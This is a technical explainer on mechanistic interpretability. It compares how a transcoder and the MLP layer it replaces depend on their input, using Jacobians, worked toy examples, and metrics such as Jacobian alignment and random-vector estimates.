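# Comparing a transcoder's input dependence with the Jacobian of the MLP it replaces

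## What do a transcoder and the MLP it replaces each read?

A transcoder is a wide, sparsely active network trained to reproduce the output of one language-model layer, usually a multilayer perceptron (MLP), so that researchers can read the layer's computation as interactions between interpretable units. A transcoder can predict the MLP's output well while depending on different parts of the input, so the two respond differently when the input changes. Anyone who traces a behaviour back through such a transcoder will identify the wrong causes. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), an informal note that expresses low confidence throughout, compares this to sorting, where many algorithms produce the same sorted list and the list doesn't show which one ran. A survey, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), also warns that a transcoder that looks clear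 and predicts well may rely on shortcuts or memorised cases.

### The vector that both layers receive

At each token position a transformer maintains a running vector, the residual stream. Attention layers carry information from earlier positions to later ones. MLPs transform each position's vector on its own. Both kinds of layer add their output to the stream and overwrite nothing, which Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, express as two additions per block:

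x_mid = x_pre + (the sum of the attention heads' outputs)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

The residual stream that reaches an MLP is the token's embedding plus the outputs of all earlier attention heads and MLPs.

"Reading" is shorthand for taking a dot product. A component reads a direction if its output depends on how far the residual stream extends along that direction, and ignores it otherwise. Components can read quite selectively. In two language models, *Talking Heads* found that earlier layers write certain features into low-rank subspaces of a few dimensions (three in one GPT-2 case), and that later layers read them from the same subspaces.

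A transcoder reads the same vector as the MLP it replaces. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained an open collection of transcoders for Google's Gemma 3 models. Each one reads the residual stream just after the normalisation step that rescales it for the MLP. Any information that the normalisation removes is therefore missing from both layers' input. If an upstream component matters more to one layer than to the other, the difference must come from how each layer processes that vector.

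### Neurons and features

Most current open models use a gated MLP. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, a preprint on the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, write it as

MLP(x) = W_down(σ(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and σ is a smooth curve, close to zero for very negative inputs and close to the identity for large positive ones. Each neuron owns one row of W_gate and one row of W_up. It takes the dot product of the input with both, passes the first through σ, and multiplies the results. The product is the neuron's activation, and it scales the neuron's column of W_down, which is the direction the neuron writes. A single neuron therefore reads two directions, and how much it cares about one depends on what it found along the other. Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 such neurons in each MLP, all reading a stream of 2,560 dimensions.

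Neurons make awkward units of explanation because many of them respond to several unrelated concepts. Transcoders swap them for a larger set of units that are mostly silent; a second survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), defines a transcoder simply as a sparse mapping from a component's input to its output. The usual form is

TC(x) = W_dec σ(W_enc x + b_enc) + b_dec

with σ now a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, or one of its relatives. Each unit is called a feature. Its row of W_enc is its encoder direction, the one it reads, and its column of W_dec is its decoder direction, the one it writes. One of the Gemma Scope transcoders for Gemma 3 4B has about 262,000 features, of which an average of 47 are active on a token at the layer where Shabalin and Piotrowski counted them. That average goes by the name L0.

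A transcoder feature's encoder direction indicates which inputs cause the feature to fire, and researchers use it to interpret features. Dunefsky and colleagues took a transcoder feature for the first MLP of GPT-2 small and computed the dot product of its encoder direction with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". From these they inferred that the feature responds to European, mainly Polish, surnames, without looking at any text on which it fired. The inference holds for the feature, but it doesn't show whether the MLP responds to the same thing.

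Training does little to settle it. The loss that Dunefsky and colleagues minimise is

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z(x)‖₁

where z(x) is the vector of feature activations and λ sets the price of activity. The first term is the squared output error and the second pushes most activations to zero. Other recipes change how they get sparsity. A TopK transcoder keeps the K largest activations and zeroes the rest; a JumpReLU one zeroes every activation below a learned threshold, usually with a penalty on the number of features that survive. Under any of these the transcoder's score depends on its outputs and its sparsity at the training inputs. No term measures how the output moves when the input does.

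### Why anyone wanted transcoders

The older tool was the sparse autoencoder, a network of the same shape that reconstructs its own input. Training one before an MLP and another after it gives readable features on both sides, but these features are still connected through thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so researchers could only describe the connection one input at a time. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of an experiment on a single sentence which shows that a Polish-surname feature before the MLP helps activate a feature after it. Researchers can't tell from that experiment whether an English-surname feature would have had the same effect, or whether the Polish-surname feature ever fires without having that effect.

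Replacing the MLP with a transcoder removes the path through the MLP's neurons. Each transcoder feature reads one fixed direction and writes one fixed direction. So when the analyst holds the attention patterns and normalisation factors constant, an earlier feature's influence on a later one is linear, and equals the earlier feature's activation multiplied by a fixed connection strength.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built the best-known method that relies on this property. They replace a language model's MLPs with transcoders, call the result a replacement model, and draw an attribution graph for one prompt. The graph's nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the output logits (the scores for candidate next tokens) and error terms for what the transcoders failed to reconstruct. Its edges are the linear effects between nodes. They use cross-layer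 transcoders, in which a feature reads at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one, but they note that the same procedure works with single-layer transcoders.

With the error terms added back, the replacement model reproduces the original model's outputs on that prompt exactly. This match could give false comfort, because it doesn't guarantee that the two models use the same mechanisms. Ameisen and colleagues point this out and use perturbation experiments to check. Olah describes the move from autoencoders to transcoders as a more radical change than it seemed at the time, because it meant studying computation instead of representation. A transcoder with readable features and low error can be wrong about how the model got from one vector to the next, whereas an autoencoder that does equally well on both measures may be clumsy but won't mislead anyone about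 what a vector contains.

### The Jacobian

The Jacobian is the standard way to describe how a layer's output depends on its input, and it can be used to compare two layers whatever their internal parts. It is a matrix computed at a particular input, where the entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output coordinate i changes as input coordinate j increases. Multiplying the matrix by a small change in the input gives a good approximation of the change in the output. For Gemma 3 4B, the matrix has 2,560 rows and 2,560 columns, or about 6.6 million entries, and each token has its own matrix.

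*Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* (Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary update from Anthropic, calls a replacement layer mechanistically faithful to the degree that it responds to changes in its input as the MLP does. For very small changes, measuring this means comparing the layer's Jacobian with the MLP's.

The gated MLP's Jacobian follows from the product rule. With g = W_gate x and u = W_up x,

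J_MLP(x) = W_down [diag(σ′(g) ⊙ u) W_gate + diag(σ(g)) W_up]

where diag(·) places a vector on the diagonal of a square matrix, so that each entry scales one neuron's row. A nudge reaches a neuron by two routes. It can shift the gate, and then the effect is proportional to u and to the slope of σ; or it can shift the other factor, and then the effect is proportional to how far open the gate already is.

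The transcoder's is simpler. A ReLU has slope one when its feature is active and zero when it isn't, so

J_TC(x) = the sum, over active features f, of d_f e_fᵀ

with e_f the encoder direction and d_f the decoder direction. The product d_f e_fᵀ is a matrix that measures a nudge along e_f and sends the result out along d_f. The biases affect the table only by helping to decide which features are active, and how strongly an active feature fires doesn't affect it at all. (McDougall and colleagues also release skip transcoders, which add a linear term W_skip x to the output. Their Jacobian gains a fixed matrix W_skip, the same on every token.)

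For example, suppose a transcoder has three input coordinates, three output coordinates, no biases and two active features. Feature 1 has encoder vector (1, 0, 0) and decoder vector (0, 2, 0). Feature 2 has encoder vector (0, 1, 1) and decoder vector (1, 0, 0). Feature 1 depends only on the first input coordinate and affects only the second output coordinate, so its contribution to the Jacobian is a matrix with a 2 in the second row and first column and zeros elsewhere. Feature 2 contributes the first row, (0, 1, 1). The sum is a Jacobian with rows (0, 1, 1), (2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0).

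At the input (1, 2, 1), the features have activations 1 and 3, and the output is (3, 2, 0). If the input moves along (0, 1, −1) to (1, 2.5, 0.5), feature 2's activation is still 2.5 + 0.5 = 3, and the output doesn't change. The Jacobian also gives zero change in this direction, because each of its rows has a dot product of zero with (0, 1, −1).

Suppose instead that feature 2 read (0, 1.5, 0). At (1, 2, 1) its activation would still be 3 and the output still (3, 2, 0), so we could not distinguish the two versions by that output. At (1, 2.5, 0.5) the altered version gives (3.75, 2, 0). If one upstream component had written the second input coordinate and another the third, we would attribute the original feature's activation to both components, but the altered feature's activation only to the one that wrote the second coordinate.

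### What it means to ignore a direction

A transcoder completely ignores many input directions. As Lindsey and colleagues point out, the rank of its Jacobian, which is the number of independent directions it can respond to, cannot exceed the number of active features. On a token with 47 active features in Gemma 3 4B, a transcoder without a skip term responds to at most 47 independent directions in the 2,560-dimensional input. Small changes along the remaining 2,513 or more directions have no effect on its output. A larger change can push an inactive feature over its threshold, but the Jacobian does not capture this effect.

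An MLP has no such hard floor. The simplest way for it to ignore a direction on every possible input would be for that direction to be orthogonal to every row of W_gate and W_up. Together they have 20,480 rows in a space of 2,560 dimensions, and if any 2,560 of those rows are linearly independent, no such direction exists. An MLP can more easily ignore a direction on one particular input, because many gates may be nearly shut, or the changes in different neurons may cancel when W_down adds them up. But exact cancellation would be a coincidence, and the smooth functions used for σ approach zero without generally reaching it. A response of exactly zero is therefore unlikely, so saying that an MLP ignores a direction means that its response to that direction is small compared with its response to others. If a unit nudge in a typical direction moves the output by 1, and a unit nudge in another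 direction moves it by 0.01, it seems fair to call the second direction "ignored". At 0.2 it is much less clear, and there is no natural cutoff between the two.

The answer also changes from token to token, even for a single neuron. When a neuron's gate is well open, Shabalin and Piotrowski show, its sensitivity to the input is approximately

u_i × (its row of W_gate) + g_i × (its row of W_up)

and the two rows are close to perpendicular in the models they surveyed. Assume for simplicity that the rows also have equal length. On a token where g_i and u_i are both 4, the neuron responds to the sum of its two rows and, to first order, not at all to their difference. On a token where g_i is 4 and u_i is −4, it responds to the difference and not to the sum. The weights are the same in both cases. Nor is this a rare corner of the neuron's behaviour, since strong activations of the two kinds turn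 out to be about equally common.

Unlike the neuron, a transcoder feature reads one fixed encoder direction at constant strength while it is active. The transcoder can follow the neuron's change of direction only by switching to different features. Researchers have to measure token by token whether the new features read what the MLP is reading, and early measurements show a poor match. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski report a cosine similarity of about 0.3 between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's, where 1 would mean that they match up to scale.

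## Why can a transcoder match the MLP's output and still depend on the wrong inputs?

Matching outputs is often enough to recover the right inputs. Suppose an MLP simply returns a, one coordinate of the residual stream, while another coordinate holds b = a + n, where n is independent noise with mean zero and variance σ². A linear layer that predicts w₁a + w₂b has an expected squared error of

(w₁ + w₂ − 1)² E[a²] + w₂²σ²

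which is zero only at w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0. If σ is small, b correlates with a almost perfectly, and least squares still gives b no weight, because any weight on b would carry noise into the output. Correlated inputs alone, then, don't mislead a transcoder.

The protection weakens as the noise shrinks. At σ = 0, only the sum w₁ + w₂ matters, so weights of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (5, −4) fit equally well. At σ = 0.01, with E[a²] = 1, reading b instead of a adds just 0.0001 to the error, and gradient descent moves weight from b to a roughly 40,000 times more slowly than it corrects the sum. Weight decay can also outweigh the noise. If we add the penalty μ(w₁² + w₂²) and hold w₁ + w₂ at 1, the best weight on b is μ/(σ² + 2μ). This is close to zero when σ² is much larger than μ and close to one half when σ² is much smaller.

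A transcoder that matches the MLP's output can depend on the wrong inputs only if one input is exactly or nearly a function of the others on the data, or if training includes a penalty that is lower for the wrong dependence than for the right one. Transcoder training always includes some pressure towards sparsity, which can favour the wrong dependence in this way.

### Example A: a shortcut that saves features

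In this hand-made example, three inputs a₁, a₂ and a₃ are each 0 or 1. Attention has already written a fourth input, c, which is 1 when all three are 1 and 0 otherwise. The MLP returns (ReLU(a₁), ReLU(a₂), ReLU(a₃)), which does not depend on c.

A faithful transcoder would have one feature per output. A different transcoder could have four features. One is ReLU(c), which writes (1, 1, 1), and the other three are ReLU(aᵢ − 2c) for i = 1, 2, 3, each of which writes only to output i. When c is 0, the three ReLU(aᵢ − 2c) features reproduce the MLP's outputs. When c is 1, each of these three receives 1 − 2 = −1 and outputs 0, and ReLU(c) produces all three outputs. The transcoder matches the MLP exactly on all eight inputs that can occur.

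The shortcut is also sparser. With all three inputs on, it has one active feature, while the faithful version has three. Some training methods multiply each activation by the length of the feature's decoder direction before penalising it, so that a transcoder can't lower its penalty by shrinking activations and lengthening decoders to compensate. With this weighting, the penalty is √3 (about 1.73) for the shortcut and 3 for the faithful version. Shabalin and Piotrowski use a penalty of this kind for their JumpReLU transcoders, but pass each weighted activation through a tanh that soon levels off, which would bring the two penalties to almost exactly 1 and 3. A TopK transcoder with only two active features per token couldn't use the faithful solution here without getting one output wrong.

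At the input where everything is on, the MLP's Jacobian has ones linking each aᵢ to its own output and zeros in the column for c. The transcoder's has ones in the column for c and zeros everywhere else. The two matrices share no nonzero entry, so their cosine similarity is 0. Changing one input at a time, with the others held fixed, brings the difference out in the outputs:

| Change from a₁ = a₂ = a₃ = c = 1 | MLP output | Transcoder output |
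|---|---|---|
| none | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| set a₁ to 0 | (0, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| set c to 0.5 | (1, 1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |
| set c to 0 | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |

Halving c exposes the transcoder's dependence on it, but deleting c does not. In the bottom row, where c is deleted, the three ordinary features switch back on and the output is right again, so a deletion test would suggest that the transcoder, like the MLP, does not depend on c.

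A check for linear redundancy among the inputs wouldn't reveal much either. The three aᵢ completely determine c, but if they are independent and each is on half the time, the best linear prediction of c from them explains only three sevenths of its variance.

Data on which c disagrees with the aᵢ raises the shortcut's loss. Suppose that on a fraction p of tokens attention wrongly writes c = 1 with one of the three inputs off. The shortcut then has a squared error of 1 on each of those tokens. If a fraction q of tokens have all three inputs on, and λ multiplies the decoder-weighted penalty, the shortcut reduces the penalty term by about 1.27λq. It therefore has the lower loss of the two when p is below 1.27λq. For q = 1/8 and λ = 0.01, the losses are equal at about one bad token in 630, so an occasional counterexample may not be enough to rule out the shortcut. The reduction depends on λ and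 q only through their product. Olah found something similar in a toy transcoder of an absolute-value layer, where the product of data repetition and sparsity pressure controlled whether a memorising feature appeared.

### Example B: doing attention's work again

Suppose attention has computed g, which is 1 when a₁ and a₂ are both 1 and 0 otherwise, and the MLP returns ReLU(g). A transcoder feature could compute ReLU(g) or ReLU(a₁ + a₂ − 1), which is also 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 for the other three combinations. Either feature matches the MLP's output exactly, and both fire on the same tokens at the same strength, so neither the output error nor any activation penalty, including a sparsity penalty, can distinguish them.

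But someone who reads ReLU(a₁ + a₂ − 1) will conclude that this MLP layer combines a₁ with a₂, when attention combined them and the MLP only passed on the result. An attribution graph would have edges from a₁ and a₂ but none from g. If we delete g while leaving a₁ and a₂ on, the MLP's output falls to 0 while the transcoder's stays at 1.

The MLP's output does depend on a₁ and a₂ through attention. If we edit the prompt so that a₁ is off, attention writes g = 0, and both the MLP and the transcoder return 0. The transcoder gets the total effect of a₁ right but its direct effect on the MLP wrong. Experiments that only change the prompt cannot distinguish the two features. To distinguish them, an experimenter has to intervene on the residual stream so that g no longer matches the inputs attention computed it from.

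There is also a continuum of features in between. For any t from 0 to 1,

ReLU((1 − t)g + t(a₁ + a₂ − 1))

gives the right output on every input that occurs. At t = 0 its Jacobian matches the MLP's exactly, at t = ½ the cosine similarity is about 0.58, and at t = 1 it is 0. Where training ends up along this line depends on the random starting weights and the optimiser, because the loss is flat.

Noise in g would give the feature that reads g a lower error than the one that reads a₁ and a₂. Suppose attention adds independent noise to g with a standard deviation of 0.1, small enough to keep "on" and "off" values well apart. The feature that reads a₁ and a₂ can't reproduce the noise, and if the two inputs are independent and each on half the time, its mean squared error is 0.00625. Reading g gives a better fit, but a plain ReLU(g) would also fire weakly on half of the "off" tokens, making it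 less sparse. A JumpReLU feature that reads g with a threshold of 0.5 fires on the same tokens as the feature that reads a₁ and a₂, and its error is 0.00375. At equal sparsity, reading the right input therefore lowers the error by 0.0025, or a little over 1% of the variance of the MLP's output. With a tenth of the noise, this difference is a hundred times smaller.

### What agreement on the data leaves open

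A and B are small instances of a general result from *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, in which Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) studied gradient-based explanations of classifiers. They assume that the data lie on a smooth d-dimensional surface, the data manifold, inside a D-dimensional input space, with d much smaller than D. They prove that one can extend any smooth function on the surface to a smooth function on the whole space, keeping its values on the surface and choosing its derivatives perpendicular to the surface almost freely.

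Suppose the data lie in a hyperplane, so that every data point x satisfies h·x = 0 for some nonzero vector h. Adding λ(h·x) to a model's output then changes nothing on the data but adds λh to the gradient. Anders and colleagues give the example of a bank that scores loan applicants with weights of 0.9 on gender and 0.1 on income. The bank adds a third input, taxes, which is always 0.4 times income. It can then add 1000 × (0.4 × income − taxes) to the score without changing any decision, because this term is zero for every applicant. The weights become 0.9 on gender, 400.1 on income and −1000 on taxes, so the gradient makes gender seem almost irrelevant even though the model still discriminates by it.

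A transcoder has the same freedom. If h·x = 0 on every token, adding any multiple of h to a feature's encoder direction leaves its activations unchanged, so the output error and sparsity also stay the same, but the Jacobian changes wherever the feature is active. Example B nearly meets this condition. The relation a₁ + a₂ − 1 = g holds for three of the four input combinations and fails only when both inputs are off, where the ReLU removes the difference.

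Matching outputs on the data does fix some derivatives. If two functions are equal everywhere on the surface, they must change at the same rate along any path within it. Exact output matching would therefore fix the effect of the transcoder's Jacobian in d directions and leave it unconstrained in the other D − d. How serious this is depends on d, and the theorem's small d is a general assumption about machine-learning data, not a measurement on residual streams. In examples A and B, the inputs are isolated points, so matching outputs there doesn't fix any derivatives.

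The theorem allows any smooth function, whereas a transcoder has a fixed form and often only a few dozen active features per token, so it can't represent many of the functions the theorem covers. But the theorem also assumes perfect agreement, and approximate agreement constrains derivatives much less. A staircase with small steps stays close to a ramp everywhere, yet every tread has slope zero. Similarly, a transcoder whose features switch on and off at nearly constant strength could closely follow the MLP's output while having the wrong Jacobian, even along the directions in which the data vary.

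For their most striking results, Anders and colleagues also added a term to the training loss that pulled image classifiers' explanations towards a picture of the number 42. The resulting explanations closely resembled the picture, while accuracy changed by about 0.2%. Nobody trains a transcoder to have a misleading Jacobian, but Anders and colleagues argue that ordinary training leaves the perpendicular part of the gradient essentially random. Under plain gradient descent, each token on which a transcoder feature fires changes the feature's encoder direction by a multiple of that token's input vector, so any component perpendicular to all of those inputs keeps its random starting value.

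Shabalin and Piotrowski's results for one layer of Gemma 3 4B fit this account. They compared the starting weights of their TopK transcoders with the trained weights. Features that closely match a single MLP neuron in both the encoder and the decoder, which they call neuron features, had turned roughly perpendicular to their starting directions. The other features had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with theirs. Runs that differed only in their random seed also shared few features. At a width of 256,000, about 8% of features had a close counterpart in the other run, though these made up a fifth of all activations. Neither number is conclusive, because different sets of features can add up to the same Jacobian, and in a JumpReLU transcoder most of the features still in use had moved well away from their starting directions.

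Ladner and Althoff (2026) provide more direct evidence that transcoders and MLPs differ close to the data. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, they replaced words in a sentence with synonyms, collected the resulting residual-stream vectors at each layer of GPT-2, and looked for the largest difference between the MLP's output and the transcoder's anywhere in the convex region around those vectors. They used attacks to find a lower bound on this difference and a formal verifier to prove an upper bound. The difference was substantial in every layer and grew in later ones. They compared outputs and not Jacobians, but if two continuous layers agree at one point and disagree at another, their Jacobians must differ somewhere on the line between. The evidence is limited because the region includes blends of vectors that no sentence produces, and because the difference includes whatever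 error the transcoder already had on the original sentence.

### How far can a single layer diverge?

Olah gives a reason to think the problem is limited. Each transcoder replaces one step of the model and has to match the true output after a single nonlinearity, which leaves little room for a different mechanism. In his sorting comparison, forcing one algorithm to match another's memory after every step would probably force the two to be the same. He makes this point in passing, without testing it, and adds that transcoders can still diverge.

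The argument is more convincing when the upstream computation is complicated. If g in example B were instead 1 when an odd number of n inputs are on, one feature that reads g would be enough to copy the MLP. A transcoder that ignores g could give each odd combination its own feature, with never more than one active at a time, but this would take 2ⁿ⁻¹ features, or 512 when n is 10. It could instead use n features that respond to the number of inputs that are on, but then as many as n would be active at once. Reading g takes only one feature, so limits on width and sparsity both push training towards the right input.

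That leaves the computations that one layer of ReLUs can easily redo, such as copying an input or checking whether several inputs are on together. Examples A and B use only these. Both also pass Olah's test, because the transcoder's output after its single step is exactly right on every input that occurs. Comparing memory step by step can only reveal differences that show up on the inputs used. For example, two different sorting algorithms may both leave memory unchanged if they only ever receive lists already in order, and the comparison would then find them identical.

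### A layer whose neurons are known

Nobody knows which features a transcoder should find in an ordinary MLP. To avoid this problem, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small five-layer language model with sparse MLPs on children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 ReLU neurons, of which only the eight most active fire on each token. The researchers then trained a transcoder of the same form, width and sparsity on the middle layer, so it could have copied that layer's MLP exactly.

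The transcoder's output error was about 1%. To test whether it had recovered the true neurons, each neuron's input direction was compared with the most similar encoder direction in the transcoder. The cosine similarities averaged 0.56, and the same procedure for output directions gave 0.71. For comparison, the best match among 8,192 random directions in a 256-dimensional space would be about 0.24. The transcoder therefore recovered much of the layer's structure, but its encoder directions still differed substantially from the neurons' input directions despite its low output error.

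Korznikov and colleagues draw a more favourable conclusion. They argue that a transcoder can't learn unfaithful solutions as an autoencoder can, because it must reproduce the MLP's behaviour across the input distribution. A sparse autoencoder trained on the same layer's output reached only 0.46 for output directions, which supports their view that transcoders are more faithful than autoencoders. But 0.56 is hard to reconcile with the claim that a transcoder can't learn unfaithful solutions.

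The average may exaggerate the problem, since it gives rarely and constantly firing neurons equal weight, and poor matches for rare neurons would do little harm to the output. It also doesn't show whether the remaining differences had no effect on the loss or the optimiser just failed to remove them. But input directions matched less well than output directions in all five sparsity settings tested, as the off-manifold argument would predict. An error in a decoder direction changes the output every time the feature fires, while an error in an encoder direction changes it only if the data vary along that error.

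## How is a transcoder's input dependence compared with the MLP's?

Olah argues for comparing the two layers' Jacobians because, unlike weights, they stay the same when the same function is written with different weights. For example, doubling a ReLU feature's encoder direction and bias while halving its decoder direction, or listing the features in a different order, changes the weights but not the function or its Jacobian. Comparing weights therefore would not show whether the two layers depend on their input in the same way. Following a ReLU layer's Jacobian across tokens also shows which units were active together.

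### Difference and alignment

Let ΔJ = J_MLP(x) − J_TC(x). The squared Frobenius difference, ‖ΔJ‖², is the sum of the squares of all its entries. Jacobian alignment, which Lindsey and colleagues call Jacobian correlation, is

cos(J_TC, J_MLP) = ⟨J_TC, J_MLP⟩ / (‖J_TC‖ ‖J_MLP‖)

where ⟨A, B⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds up the products.

Suppose the MLP's Jacobian is the 2×2 identity matrix. A transcoder whose Jacobian is half the identity has an alignment of 1 and a squared difference of 0.5. Its alignment is perfect even though it responds half as strongly as the MLP to every small input change, because the cosine ignores scale. A transcoder whose Jacobian has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0) has an alignment of 0.71 and a squared difference of 1. It matches the MLP along the first input direction but does not respond to the second.

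The two metrics are related. If r is the ratio ‖J_TC‖/‖J_MLP‖ and c is the alignment, then

‖ΔJ‖² / ‖J_MLP‖² = 1 − 2rc + r²

For a fixed c, this is smallest at r = c, where it equals 1 − c². So if the alignment is 0.3, the relative squared difference is at least 0.91, however the transcoder's Jacobian is rescaled.

Both metrics describe one token at a time, so we have to average them over tokens. Shabalin and Piotrowski used 64 web-text sequences of 128 tokens and dropped the first three positions of each, which leaves at most 8,000 tokens. They also discarded positions where no feature was active or the MLP's Jacobian was almost zero. Averaging the cosine gives every token equal weight, but the tokens with the largest Jacobians dominate the average of the raw squared difference unless we first divide each token's value by its ‖J_MLP‖².

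### Estimating the difference with random vectors

Building the full Jacobian of a Gemma 3 4B MLP takes about 67 billion multiplications per token. That is affordable for 8,000 tokens but hardly for the 400 million on which Shabalin and Piotrowski trained their JumpReLU transcoders. Olah avoids the cost by multiplying ΔJ by a random vector v. If the entries of v are uncorrelated with mean zero and variance one, then

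E‖ΔJ v‖² = tr(ΔJ E[vvᵀ] ΔJᵀ) = tr(ΔJ ΔJᵀ) = ‖ΔJ‖²

where tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For vectors of another length a constant factor corrects the result; for random unit vectors in 2,560 dimensions it is 2,560.

For example, let ΔJ have rows (1, 1) and (0, 0), so that ‖ΔJ‖² = 2. If v = (1, 1), then ΔJv is (2, 0), and its squared length is 4. If v = (1, −1), then ΔJv is (0, 0), and its squared length is 0. The other two choices of signs repeat these values, so the mean is 2, which equals ‖ΔJ‖².

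Forward-mode differentiation gives J v without ever constructing J. It carries a small change through the layer alongside the ordinary computation and applies the chain rule at each step. For the gated MLP, with g = W_gate x and u = W_up x as before, this gives

J_MLP v = W_down [σ′(g) ⊙ u ⊙ (W_gate v) + σ(g) ⊙ (W_up v)]

which needs the same three matrix multiplications as running the layer, or about 79 million multiplications. The transcoder is cheaper still once we know which features are active. With 47 of them, J_TC v takes 47 dot products with encoder directions and a weighted sum of 47 decoder directions. Olah mentions backpropagation, which naturally produces wᵀJ for a vector w on the output side. That works too, because a matrix and its transpose have the same Frobenius norm.

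A single vector gives a noisy estimate. In the 2×2 example, the standard deviation is 2, as large as the mean. The noise is smaller when the disagreement covers many directions. If the disagreement is spread evenly over 200 directions and v is Gaussian, the standard deviation from one vector is 10% of the mean. Averaging over thousands of tokens reduces the noise further, but finding the tokens with the worst mismatch requires several vectors per token. The same vectors can also be used to estimate the alignment, because the average of (J_TC v)·(J_MLP v) is ⟨J_TC, J_MLP⟩.

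### One feature at a time

A low alignment doesn't reveal which features are at fault. To find out, Shabalin and Piotrowski compare each feature's own contribution, d_f e_fᵀ, with the MLP's whole Jacobian, and average the cosine over the tokens where the feature is active. It works out to

cos(d_f e_fᵀ, J_MLP) = d_fᵀ J_MLP e_f / (‖d_f‖ ‖e_f‖ ‖J_MLP‖)

so the score is high when a nudge along the feature's encoder direction moves the MLP's output along the feature's decoder direction.

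These scores are small even for perfect features. If an MLP's Jacobian is the 100×100 identity, a feature that reads and writes the first coordinate is exactly right but scores only 0.1, because it accounts for one of the hundred directions. The score is therefore mainly useful for comparing features in the same layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski compute the equivalent score for individual neurons, which shows roughly how a real part of the MLP would score.

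The score can also undervalue features that match the MLP only in combination. Suppose the MLP returns its first input coordinate. One feature reads (1, 1), another reads (0, −1), and both write to the first output coordinate. At the input (1, −0.5) both are active, their contributions add up to exactly the MLP's Jacobian, and the alignment is 1. Individually, the first feature scores 0.71 and the second scores 0, yet removing the second would lower the transcoder's alignment to 0.71. It is safer to test a group of features by adding up their contributions before taking the cosine, as Shabalin and Piotrowski also do. Averaging only over active tokens has another drawback, since a feature that fires once in a million tokens counts as much in a plot of features as one that fires constantly.

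### One source at a time

Someone tracing a circuit usually wants to know whether the transcoder gives the right credit to a particular attention head or earlier feature. If that component wrote the vector s into the residual stream, we can compare J_TC s with J_MLP s. Here s has to include whatever rescaling the normalisation step applies before the layer. A convenient summary is the credit ratio

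q = (J_TC s)·(J_MLP s) / ‖J_MLP s‖²

A value above 1 means the transcoder overstates the source's effect along the direction in which the MLP responds to it, and a value below 1 means it understates that effect. The ratio leaves out any response in other directions, so we should also report the length of ΔJ s. If only one output direction w matters, such as the encoder direction of a later feature, we can compare wᵀJ_TC s with wᵀJ_MLP s.

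In Example A, the transcoder takes a shortcut through c. At the input where everything is on, the MLP's response for the component that wrote a₁ is (1, 0, 0) and the transcoder's is zero, so q = 0. For the attention head that wrote c, the MLP's response is zero and the transcoder's is (1, 1, 1). The ratio is undefined for this head, but ΔJ s has a length of 1.73, all of which the transcoder wrongly attributes to the head.

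High overall alignment doesn't guarantee that every source gets the right credit. Suppose the MLP's Jacobian is the 100×100 identity and the transcoder's is the same except for a zero in one diagonal entry. The alignment is 0.995, but a head that writes only along the corresponding coordinate gets no credit.

This source-level test is derived from the definition of the Jacobian and is not an established transcoder metric. In the most similar published experiment, Ameisen and colleagues perturb an upstream feature by a finite amount and compare the effects in the original and replacement models. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, another precedent, trains autoencoders on a component's inputs and outputs so that the Jacobian between the two sets of features, rather than between raw coordinates, is sparse. This method is meant to simplify one component's computation, not to check a replacement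 against the original.

### Weighting by how the input varies

The plain Frobenius norm treats every input direction alike, including directions along which the residual stream never moves. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the layer's inputs, we can use

tr(ΔJ Σ ΔJᵀ)

which is the expected value of ‖ΔJ v‖² when v has covariance Σ. A direction that never varies then counts for nothing. There is no need to store Σ, because the difference between the inputs at two random tokens, divided by √2, has the right covariance and can serve as v. Dividing the result by tr(J_MLP Σ J_MLPᵀ) puts it on a relative scale.

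Applying this weighting to transcoders is a derivation too, though related ideas appear in research on distillation, where a student network learns to imitate a teacher. Srinivas and Fleuret (2018), in *Knowledge Transfer with Jacobian Matching*, showed that distilling on inputs with a little added noise is equivalent to matching Jacobians. For a squared-error loss and noise of variance τ² in every direction, a first-order expansion gives

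E‖error at the noisy input‖² ≈ ‖error at the clean input‖² + τ²‖ΔJ‖²

The noise's covariance determines how ΔJ is weighted. *Diversity Matters When Learning From Ensembles* (2021) argues that when the data lie near a low-dimensional surface, the student learns little from noise that is equal in all directions, because most of it points away from the surface. The paper proposes choosing the perturbations using the teacher's Jacobian rather than the data's covariance.

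For circuit analysis, the weighting can remove too much. In the earlier example, the MLP returns a, and a second coordinate b equals a plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. If the transcoder reads b instead, ΔJ is the row (1, −1). The unweighted squared difference is 2, but the weighted one is 0.0001, which is exactly the variance of the output error that reading b adds. When both layers are linear, tr(ΔJ Σ ΔJᵀ) is always the variance of the output error, so the weighting discards just the disagreement that training on outputs failed to correct. The weighted difference is therefore a sensible measure of whether a mismatch matters for ordinary variation in the input, but it can miss incorrect attribution to a head that wrote a.

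The weighted difference is still large for the shortcut in Example A. If the three aᵢ are independent and each is on half the time, the weighted difference at the all-on input is about 0.70, compared with 0.75 for the MLP's own Jacobian weighted in the same way. The covariance matrix captures only part of the relation between c and the aᵢ because that relation isn't linear.

### Normalisation can decide the score

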